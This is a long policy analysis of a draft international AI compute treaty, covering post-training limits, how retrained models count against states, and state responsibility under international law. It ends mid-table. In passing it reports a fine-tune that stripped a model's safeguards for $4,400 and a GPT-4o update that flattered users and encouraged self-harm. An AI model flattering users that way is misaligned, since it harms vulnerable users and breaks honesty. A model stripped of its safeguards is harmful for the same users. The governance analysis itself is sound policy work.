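This is a form of the added-compute rule. Each state answers only for training under its own jurisdiction, except that no state answers for training a base model older than the treaty. Moonshot used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, six times what the draft would allow for a new model, but that compute would not count against China, the United States or any other state. With the inspectors' approval, a company could add 10^23 FLOP to Kimi K2.5, bringing the total to 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, although no company could lawfully use that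 much compute to train a model from scratch.

The base model still matters indirectly, because a company that starts from an old model gets only a tenth of the allowance for a new one. This smaller allowance is a crude substitute for the inheritance rule, which would count the base model's compute.

Like the threshold in California's SB 1047, the allowance is a fixed number, so the modifier doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the base model. The allowance is about 1.7% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, and would be 0.1% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

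The draft limits individual runs and does not give states a total budget. A hundred American companies could each add 9 × 10^22 FLOP to a Chinese model without the United States exceeding any limit. This avoids the double-counting that is a problem under an inheritance rule, but there would be no record of how much retraining a country had done overall.

If a treaty doesn't count the compute used to train base models before it takes effect, developers have a reason to train and publish the largest models they can before then. Barnett expects some governments might stockpile chips in anticipation of a ban. Stockpiling models would be easier, since they fit on a few hard drives. MIRI's explanation of the thresholds imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, long enough for several new generations of models.

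### Models made after the treaty

It is unclear whether the 10^23 FLOP limit also covers models created after the treaty takes effect. The commentary says the limit is "meant to apply" to models created earlier. But Article IV prohibits every post-training run above the limit, and the definition of post-training includes any training run after a model's pre-training. The definition of the limit mentions older models only as an example. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) also describes a general ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

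The broad reading fits the wording better, and a tribunal would normally start from the wording. But it has an odd consequence. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and wants to use another 2 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The second stage would be illegal because it is post-training, even though the total would be well below 10^24 FLOP and the company could lawfully have used all 7 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training.

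The narrow reading avoids this but leaves a larger gap. If one company adds almost 10^23 FLOP to Kimi K2.5 after the treaty takes effect, the result is arguably a new model. A second company could then claim the higher limit and add up to 10^24 FLOP. The drafters could close the gap by applying the lower limit to any model descended, directly or indirectly, from one that existed before the treaty.

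Neither reading deals clearly with two developers who split the training of a new model. The second developer could argue that it is completing the first developer's pre-training, and each could then use almost 10^24 FLOP. The definition rules out this argument for an older model.

### Successive training runs

Article IV has no rule for adding up the compute used in successive training runs. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, stop, and then train it again with the same amount. Matching the compute Cursor added to make Composer 2 would take 180 runs at the limit, so nobody is likely to rebuild Composer this way, but ten or twenty runs could still change a model substantially.

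The main safeguard is that inspectors would have to approve each of these runs. The technical body would share the reports with the American and Chinese governments, so both would see a chain of runs even if the companies were in different countries, and either could refuse the next one. But they would have to judge when the chain had become too long, with no rule to go by. They would also receive no reports on runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred of those could add almost 10^24 FLOP.

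One could argue that training is still a single run if it is stopped and restarted. The draft doesn't specify when a run ends, and the argument would be weak if a different company did each part. Article VIII bans research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds, but a company that just saves its model and resumes training the next month hasn't obviously done any research.

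### Base models from countries outside the treaty

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a cap like MIRI's and assumes that China and the NATO countries would sign but that some less capable states might not. Suppose a developer in a state that has not signed trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP after the treaty takes effect and publishes it, and a company in a member state then trains it further with 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

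The company's run is within the post-training limit, so its government may permit it if the inspectors agree. Article IV does not count the 5 × 10^24 FLOP against that government, and the state where the base was trained has no obligations under the treaty. An inheritance rule would put the member state over the limit.

The narrow reading of the post-training limit would make this worse. The foreign base is not an old model, so the company could claim the right to add up to 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times what it could add to a model that everybody had before the treaty, even though no member could lawfully have trained the foreign base. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this result.

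The draft relies on preventing the development of foreign base models. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and could impose sanctions on a country pursuing superintelligence. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks and military strikes on the facilities involved. If these measures fail and somebody publishes a model anyway, Article IV has no special rule for it.

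If a company in a country outside the treaty retrains a member's published model on its own chips there, no government is responsible for the added compute. If the company rents chips in a member state instead, the coalition would monitor those chips for Article IV violations, as it would any others in that state.

### Arguments over the limits

Scher and colleagues explain why modifications need a separate limit, but they don't derive the figure of 10^23 FLOP. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. More generally, they argue that the limits should be low because nobody can tell how capable a model will be until it has been trained, when it may be too late to contain it, and because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. In a LessWrong post, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance,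 where the sensible response is to brake.

Training methods also improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for post-training, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10^23 does now. Barnett reports estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year. These figures mostly describe training whole models and may not apply to modifications, but Scher and colleagues worry about a discovery that makes fine-tuning compute much more effective, and their draft restricts research for this reason. It also has the technical body test newly trained models and lets that body's head change the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

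#### Too low for useful work?

One reader of the LessWrong post warned that governments may find the limits extreme, because the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP and California's for a frontier model is 10^26. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety rather than political feasibility. Comparing the thresholds understates the difference, since companies above the European and Californian ones mostly have to do paperwork, while the draft would prohibit the training itself. For Kimi K2.5, a company becomes a provider in the EU after adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the amount that would be illegal under the draft.

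The limit of 10^23 FLOP would stop Cursor from making a better coding assistant, and it would be especially tight for large models. Within it, a developer could train a conventional model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, but one with 400 billion parameters on only about 42 billion tokens. That may not be enough to teach the larger model a new language well.

Smaller projects would need permission too. If Sarvam, the Indian company that built a model on Mistral's weights, wanted to use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve its code and could review its data. The draft restricts what inspectors may take away, but many companies would still hate the inspections. The draft also lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses, unless the United States or China vetoes them. A company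 whose main competitors are American or Chinese might reasonably doubt that it would be treated fairly.

These drawbacks are easier to accept for someone who shares MIRI's view of the risk. A government that wanted a compute treaty mainly to slow an arms race would find a ban at 10^23 FLOP excessive.

#### Too high to prevent harm?

The fine-tune that removed most of a model's safeguards for $4,400 would not even have to be reported. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) had already argued that research was making fine-tuning cheaper and its cost easier for several people to share. It focused on malicious users outside government, and a limit on large training runs would mostly not affect them.

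Scher and colleagues defend the 10^22 FLOP threshold partly by arguing that models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. But those models were trained from scratch, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone adds 10^22 FLOP to a model already trained with hundreds of times as much.

The draft's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and a cheap fine-tune that makes a model more obedient to criminals doesn't obviously bring superintelligence closer. Even so, the limit protects against superintelligence only if existing models would remain safe after another 10^23 FLOP of training. The draft's assessment covers models as they stood in August 2025, and the base models available by the time a treaty took effect could be much more capable. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into a dangerous one, and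 argues that governments should prevent such models from being developed or released. On that view, a limit on modification comes too late for the most capable base models.

#### Hard to enforce?

Another reader of the post argued that a plan should start from what governments can enforce. This objection applies more strongly to the post-training limit than to the main one. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take two years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, which makes a secret run above that limit impractical. At the same speed, it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

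Sixteen chips have too little memory to retrain all the parameters of a model as large as Kimi K2.5 in the ordinary way, but they could retrain many smaller models. The drafters suggest the coalition might have to lower the cluster limit to eight chips, which would double the time to about five months.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A centre of that size could complete a 10^23 FLOP run in under three hours. A cluster of 100 chips would take about 12 days, but it would fit in a 12-metre container with no cooling equipment noticeable from outside. Governments would have to find it through sales records, informants or searches. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden clusters to be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits fall. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips and monitoring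 those governments already know about.

### Other proposals

The earlier draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the same main limit of 10^24 FLOP but applies it to AI systems instead of training runs. Governments would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system above the limit. The draft does not define a training run or include a rule for fine-tuning.

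The text counts the compute required to develop the system and does not exclude training by an earlier developer, so it comes closer to the inheritance rule. If a company added 9 × 10^22 FLOP to a base of 9.5 × 10^23, the finished system would be over the limit, although the same run could be lawful under MIRI's draft. The United States would also be in breach as soon as it let Cursor keep a copy of Kimi K2.5, before Cursor had trained anything.

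A ban on possession was more realistic in 2023, when far fewer models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Now that people all over the world have copies of such models, most members would be in breach on the first day. Miotti's draft also counts only 32-bit operations and gives no way to convert others, so governments would argue over how to count Cursor's 8-bit and 4-bit training.

Miotti later worked with others on *A Narrow Path* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little compute they use. That would cover Composer 2 and could cover a small but effective fine-tune. It might not cover the removal of safeguards, which makes a model more willing to help with harmful tasks without necessarily making it more capable. Regulators would also need to agree on how to measure an increase in capabilities.

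Two other proposals in the comparison have a general cap and no separate threshold for post-training. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, so Composer 2 would be far below the cap whichever developer's compute counted. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the cap at 10^25 FLOP. On the main estimate, Cursor's compute alone exceeded that. On the lower estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would be illegal only if Moonshot's compute also counted.

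Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, as meeting agreed standards for overseeing civilian AI. Other countries could then refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified countries. This would also put the main responsibility on the modifying state, because a government that let its companies retrain foreign models without proper oversight could lose its certification. But certification assesses how well a government supervises its developers, and would not by itself determine how much of a retrained model's compute to attribute to that country.

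## Which state is the modifying state, and when is it in breach?

Suppose a company incorporated in Singapore has a Chinese parent company controlled by a Canadian citizen. The Singaporean company downloads a model that a French developer trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it further on a thousand chips rented in Malaysia. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the company adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP in just under six days. That is twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

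France is the releasing state. Each of the other four countries has some link to the further training, and a treaty would have to specify which links (lawyers call them "connecting factors") make a state answerable. MIRI's draft covers any entity within a party's "jurisdiction", and the company could be within the jurisdiction of at least two of the four countries.

The word is ambiguous because states have two kinds of power over companies. A state can make laws for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals abroad, but it can normally enforce them only at home. Singapore could forbid its company to train the model anywhere in the world and fine it for disobeying, but only Malaysia could send inspectors into the data centre or cut off its electricity.

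### Chinese companies that train abroad

Chinese companies already divide their work between countries in a similar way. Many train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and run the finished models at home, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. Caijing's industry sources describe this as a compromise, because American export rules keep the companies from buying the best chips but did not, at the time, generally stop them from renting chips abroad. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

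On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, a treaty based on chip location would assign Thailand some of the training of a model that nearly everyone considers Chinese.

American politicians had been trying to close this route for some time. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would treat remote use of a chip like an export. In June two congressmen proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). By August an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote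 access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes Chinese companies trying to rent more computing capacity outside China in early November, before Washington could tighten the rules. Within days, the Commerce Department issued its control on rented computing power. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence to continue.

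### Four connecting factors

The table compares four ways of choosing the modifying state in the Singaporean company's case.

| Connecting factor | State it selects | Power to stop the training | Ease of checking | How easily a company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the chips | Malaysia | Direct | Fairly easy for large data centres | Easily, by renting elsewhere |
| Seat of the developer | Singapore | Can order the company to stop | Easy if the test is incorporation | Very easily, through a new subsidiary |
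| Ultimate parent | China | Indirect, through the parent | Difficult if ownership has many layers | With some effort |
| Nationality of those in control | Canada | Weak, mostly punishment afterwards | Difficult | By putting someone else in charge |

Identifying the modifying state by where the chips are best fits a duty to stop training, and it lets inspectors check a ledger against the country's hardware. However, commercial paperwork is a poor guide to where that hardware is. Nvidia attributes about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, according to Caijing, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

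Host countries might object to the size of the entries. A tenth of Johor's contracted capacity could power roughly 160,000 AI chips, assuming each needed about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Those chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than eighty times the cumulative compute of Composer 2. Malaysia would have to record whatever part of that went into training, even if its own developers had used none of it.

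A customer can easily change the location of the chips it uses by signing a rental contract in another country. National budgets limit the effect of such moves. If a company moves its training from Thailand to Malaysia, it uses up Malaysia's allowance instead of Thailand's, and the total for the treaty's members stays the same. Moves are a problem when they are to a country outside the treaty, or to one with a large allowance that it does not need. A government with a spare allowance might well sell access to it.

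The developer's seat is closer to the test international law normally uses for companies. In the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to let Belgium bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The Court treated the company as Canadian, whoever owned it. A company's place of incorporation is easy to check in a register, but anyone can form a new company within days. A treaty could instead use the place where the managers actually run the business, which is harder to move but also harder to prove.

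The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company is based elsewhere. This has been the rule since November 2023, and the new control applies the same test to rented computing power. The Singaporean company's thousand chips exceed the threshold of roughly 760 H100s, so a supplier who knew about the arrangement could need a licence to send them to Malaysia.

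A company can't avoid this test by creating a subsidiary, but somebody has to trace who owns it. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required licence applicants to list remote users by location and ultimate parent. Caijing lists hiding the real controller behind an offshore shell company as one way a Chinese customer could break even the older rules. Companies can also move their headquarters. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

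The ownership test suits an export control better than it would suit a compute treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. For that purpose, it matters who benefits from the computation. A treaty has to place a duty on a government that can carry it out, and China could stop the run in Malaysia only by ordering the parent company to make its subsidiary stop.

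The American rule puts pressure on host countries but places no duty on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. In effect, the bureau restricts customers based on who owns them but holds governments to account based on location.

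The export control would not substitute for a treaty either. A Chinese company that rented just under the control's threshold could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP in about four days. The control's method of counting chips is worth copying, though. Morrison Foerster explains that it adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to share work. If a company trained one model across linked sites in Malaysia and Thailand, each country could record its own share of the compute, but a limit on individual runs would have to apply to the total.

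The nationality of the people in control is the weakest basis for assigning compute to a state's ledger. The Canadian shareholder might have a second passport, leave every technical decision to others, or sell the shares halfway through the run. Canada could still prosecute a citizen who ordered illegal training abroad, which could deter some people. It is therefore reasonable to consider nationality alongside the other links, but not instead of them.

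Treaties can combine connecting factors. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it. If the company is a national of one member state but another member state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. The International Seabed Authority has interpreted control narrowly, accepting Tonga as the only sponsor of a Tongan subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company. A compute treaty that used "effective control" without defining it could end up relying on incorporation.

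For the ledger, the location of the chips seems the best single factor, because a chip can be in only one country at a time. A treaty could, however, give duties to more than one state. It could require Malaysia to supervise its data centres and Singapore to supervise its companies, so that Singapore would still have to act if Malaysia had not joined. China would also have a duty if the parent's engineers directed the training from Beijing, because they would be on Chinese territory even if the company was registered in Singapore.

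### When a company's training counts as the state's own act

A state does not necessarily break a treaty when a company does something the treaty is meant to stop. The general rules on state responsibility are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the text. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them, often as a statement of customary law.

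Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually the difficult condition to establish for a private company's training run. The Commission's articles allow attribution in only a few situations, four of which could plausibly arise here.

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as ministries, courts and the army. If a laboratory inside Malaysia's science ministry had retrained the French model, the training would be Malaysia's act. Article 5 adds bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. A private company that inspects data centres for the government would be covered during an inspection, but not while fine-tuning a chatbot to sell.

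Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have interpreted control narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but it did not treat their abuses as American acts because it had no proof that American officials had effective control of the operations concerned. A government that gives a developer a grant or cheap electricity is much less involved. According to the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the articles, state ownership is not enough either, unless the state uses its ownership to bring about the conduct.

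Article 11 applies when a state "acknowledges and adopts" conduct as its own. A state would probably meet this test if its government took over an illegal training run and insisted on completing it, but probably not if a minister only congratulated a company on its new model.

A treaty in which states promised only not to train large models themselves would therefore be nearly useless against private developers. Neither Cursor's training of Composer 2 nor the Singaporean company's run would breach it.

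### A duty not to permit

Drafters can avoid the problem by writing the duty to cover the state's own supervision. Scher and colleagues do this in Article I of the MIRI draft and in its training limits. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and undertakes not to permit activities that materially advance towards it.

With this wording, nobody has to show that the Singaporean company acted for Malaysia. The relevant conduct is the failure of Malaysian officials to license, inspect or shut down the data centre. That failure is easy to attribute to Malaysia, because the officials belong to organs of the state and Article 2 expressly includes omissions. The dispute is then about whether they did what the treaty required.

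The ICJ separated the two questions in its 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran. Militants had seized the US embassy in November 1979. The Court did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It found that the militants' conduct became Iran's own once the country's leaders approved the occupation and decided to maintain it.

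Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. With a thousand chips, the Singaporean company passes 10^23 FLOP after about 2.9 days and finishes training after 5.8. If Malaysia had failed in its duty, its breach would begin late on the third day and end when the training did.

The retrained model would still exist, but the same article distinguishes a continuing breach from the continuing effects of a past one, so keeping the model would be a further breach only if the treaty also banned possession. Malaysia would owe reparation, which could include restoring the earlier situation, for instance by having the company delete the new weights. If the company had already published them, deleting its copy would achieve little. Other states might then have to settle for an acknowledgement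 of the breach, because the damage from about three extra days of training would be hard to value.

Malaysia could not defend itself by pointing out that its own law lets foreigners rent chips, because a state's domestic law does not excuse a breach of its international obligations.

### Must the state succeed, or only try?

A duty to prevent can be an obligation of result, which the state breaches if the prohibited training takes place, however hard its officials tried to stop it. It can also be an obligation of conduct, often called due diligence, which the state breaches only if it fails to take the measures one could reasonably expect of it.

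| What happened in Malaysia | Obligation of result | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators knew about the run and let it continue | Breach | Breach |
| Malaysia had no system for checking large customers | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Regulators checked carefully, but the company disguised the run | Breach | No breach |
| Regulators discovered the run on the fourth day and stopped it | Breach | Probably no breach |

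MIRI's draft could support either reading. "Prevents" suggests that a state must ensure the training doesn't happen, while "not permit" arguably suggests that a state is in breach only if it knew about the training or was at least careless about it. Courts have tended to read duties about private conduct as requiring only due diligence, even where the wording sounds absolute.

The leading example is the February 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The law of the sea convention requires states "to ensure" that the mining companies they sponsor follow the rules. Small countries such as Nauru wanted to know whether sponsoring a company could expose them to ruinous claims. The Chamber answered that a sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain compliance, but does not have to guarantee it.

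The Chamber held that to meet this duty, a sponsoring state needs laws, regulations and a way to enforce them, and that a contract with the company isn't enough on its own. It also held that the standard of care can change with new scientific or technical knowledge and should be stricter for riskier activities. If the parties to a compute treaty believed that large training runs could endanger everyone, they would have a strong argument that due diligence requires licensing and inspection, and Malaysia could not meet that standard with only a clause in the data centre's terms of service.

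In the opinion, the Chamber also warned against companies from rich countries setting up in poorer ones to benefit from weaker regulation, and used this as a reason to apply the same general duties to rich and poor sponsors. It compared the danger to shipowners registering their vessels under flags of convenience. Data centres could similarly move to countries with small regulators if a treaty expected much less of those countries.

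But a due diligence standard can leave no one responsible for harm. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state that has taken all necessary measures is not liable for damage its company causes, even if the company cannot pay. Under a compute treaty, the equivalent would be an illegal model for which no state was responsible.

The ICJ took a similar approach to greenhouse gases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating emissions by private actors within its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its obligations, rather than the emissions themselves. The Court described the standard of care as stringent, but allowed for differences in states' capabilities.

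The Court also found both kinds of obligation in a single treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, a state's duty to prepare, submit and maintain its national climate plans is an obligation of result, while its duty to pursue measures that would achieve the plans' aims is an obligation of conduct. A compute treaty could make a similar division. Submitting a ledger on time is entirely within a government's power, so the treaty could fairly make it an obligation of result. No government can be sure of discovering every hidden training run, so the duty to look for them could be an obligation of conduct.

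A breach of an obligation of result would be easier to prove. Other states would only need evidence of the training, whereas to prove a lack of diligence they might need files from Malaysian ministries. The obligation would also give governments a strong reason to be careful. But a government that reported an illegal run it had discovered would be admitting a breach, and some would prefer to keep quiet.

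A sensible compromise would impose an obligation of result for registered data centres, where the government can station inspectors, and an obligation of due diligence for hidden clusters. Once other states had proved that the run took place, the treaty could also presume a lack of diligence and let the host state rebut this with evidence. Under the definitions in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. That presumption covers the purpose of the training but doesn't establish whether the government was at fault.

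### How other treaties make states answer for private activity

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further than either version of a duty to prevent. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Many lawyers read this as an exception to the ordinary rules of attribution, so that a private satellite operator's conduct counts as the state's own and the state is responsible even if it supervised the operator well. Others read it more narrowly, as a duty to make sure that private operators comply.

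The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies. It was easier to accept when very few companies could reach space. A government can also refuse a launch licence, and people usually notice when a rocket goes up. Applied to computing, the rule would make a state answer for every prohibited fine-tune by one of its companies, including fine-tunes small enough to run in an office.

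Article VI would not settle which state is the modifying state, because it does not define "national activities". It requires "the appropriate State" to authorise and continually supervise private bodies but does not specify which state that is. Singapore and Malaysia could each consider the other the appropriate state, and China could take no position.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more precise about connecting factors. Article VII requires each member to do several things:

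- prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states, and make it a crime
- not permit such activity in any place under its control
- extend its criminal law to its own citizens, wherever in the world they act

A compute treaty with the same provisions would require Malaysia to prohibit the run and not to permit it in the data centre. Canada would have to extend its criminal law to prohibited training by its citizens abroad, which could cover the controlling shareholder if he or she had ordered the run. Singapore's obligations would depend on where the company acted. The duty to extend criminal law abroad covers natural persons but not companies, so it might not reach a company that did everything in Malaysia. If employees ran the training remotely from an office in Singapore, they would be acting on Singaporean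 territory.

That gap would matter more for computing than it does for chemical weapons, because a developer can train a model without visiting the country where the chips are, while somebody has to be near the chemicals to make a weapon. Drafters who borrow the provision should add companies to the clause on citizens abroad.

These are also duties to legislate, which makes some breaches easy to prove. A state that never passes the required law is in breach even if nobody on its territory makes a chemical weapon. If the duty were only to prevent illegal runs, other states would have to wait until one had taken place to show a breach.

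### Two states in breach over one run

If both Malaysia and Singapore have duties, both can break them. Article 47 of the Commission's articles provides that where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, so a state can't avoid a claim just because another state was involved. In 1992 the ICJ allowed Nauru to proceed against Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island with it. The injured state may not recover more in total than the damage it suffered, and a state that pays can still seek a contribution from the others.

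Strictly speaking, Malaysia and Singapore would usually have committed two separate wrongful acts, Malaysia by failing to supervise a data centre and Singapore by failing to supervise a company. Article 47 would apply more directly if they had set up a joint agency to approve training runs and it had approved this one. Where the acts are separate, each state answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. Malaysia might have been careless, for example, while Singapore did everything it reasonably could.

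In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters, even though the Court could not establish who had laid them. Albania must have known about the mines, the Court found, and had failed to warn the ships. The Court said that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory, but it inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch over the strait. A government that closely monitored its data centres would similarly find it hard to claim it did not know about a six-day run on a thousand chips. A treaty would need to require such monitoring so that governments do not benefit from choosing not to look.

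### Recording compute and breaking the treaty

Under the law of responsibility, two states can both be at fault for one training run, but the ledger should count its compute only once. If both states entered the run's 2 × 10^23 FLOP in their national budgets, the total would be 4 × 10^23. Malaysia could record all the compute as the host, and Singapore could still be in breach for letting its company do the training.

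Space law distinguishes the state that registers an object from the states that are liable for it. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is any state that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, which are jointly and individually liable for the damage it causes. The 1975 Registration Convention requires those states to agree on which of them will enter the satellite in its national register. A compute treaty could likewise allow for one recording state and several responsible ones. It would also need a default recording state, such as the one where most of the computation took place, in case the states could not agree.

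Most ledger entries would not involve a breach. If the company had added 5 × 10^22 FLOP with the necessary approval, Malaysia would record a lawful run. A state could also be in breach without exceeding any limit, for example by leaving that run out of its report.

Under an annual budget, a state can exceed its limit without any single run being illegal. Suppose Malaysia has a budget of 10^26 FLOP and has already recorded 9.99 × 10^25 when the Singaporean company starts a run that takes the total to 1.001 × 10^26. Under Article 15 of the Commission's articles, a breach that consists of a series of acts occurs with the act that completes it, but then extends back to the first act in the series. If the treaty defined exceeding the budget in this way, Malaysia's breach would occur during the company's run and cover the period from the start of the year, although all the earlier training had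 been within the allowance. Malaysia would therefore want the power to refuse customers well before the end of the year.

Inherited compute is another case in which a ledger error may not be a breach. Suppose a treaty capped any model's cumulative compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and counted the base model's compute against the modifying state. On the French developer's published figure of 5 × 10^24, the Singaporean company's model totals 5.2 × 10^24 and is lawful. If the developer later admits that it used 7 × 10^24, the correct total becomes 7.2 × 10^24. Under an obligation of result, Malaysia would have broken the treaty even though it had no way of knowing. Under due diligence, Malaysia would have to correct the ledger but would not have been in breach if its officials had good reason to trust the French figure.

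## What should the releasing state still answer for?

Retraining the French model could put both Malaysia and Singapore in breach of a treaty. Under most of the rules a treaty might adopt, France would only have to record its developer's 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet the Singaporean company depended heavily on the French developer. It retrained the model in under six days on a thousand rented chips, but training it from scratch on those chips would have taken almost five months. A company with a hundred chips would have needed about four years. By publishing the weights, the French developer gave a trained model to companies and governments that could not have trained one themselves.

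### Publication is permanent

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

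A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any copy that someone else downloads, and that later developers can retrain the copy without the original developer's help or knowledge.

Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to everyone at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done so themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

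The best argument for a treaty to keep some responsibility with the releasing state is that, before the weights are public, that state can deal with the model once on behalf of other governments. After release, dozens of governments may each have to supervise further training.

### The case against an open-ended charge

The same facts count against making France answer for later training, because French officials could not stop it any more than the developer could. France's responsibility would also have no end date. If someone retrained a 2026 model in 2036, France would have to revise its compute records.

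It would also not always be clear why the first developer should be held responsible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that open models often pass through several rounds of modification in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. Holding the first developer responsible is simple, but a later developer may have caused the harm.

A charge of this kind would discourage open release, which some researchers would welcome for the most capable models. *MAIAM* would keep those models closed, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. But a charge based on later compute would discourage the wrong releases. It would be largest for the models people found most useful to retrain, whether for medical research or for a language that large companies neglect, and close to zero for a dangerous model that criminals could use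 after a $4,400 fine-tune.

### Regulating the original developer or the modifier

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options for the EU and the UK. In the paper, the upstream developer is the company that trained the original model, and a downstream developer is anyone who modifies it. The last column of the table extends these options to states.

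| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Nearest equivalent in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification | The rules cover many small firms, which may know little about the base model | Duties on the modifying state |
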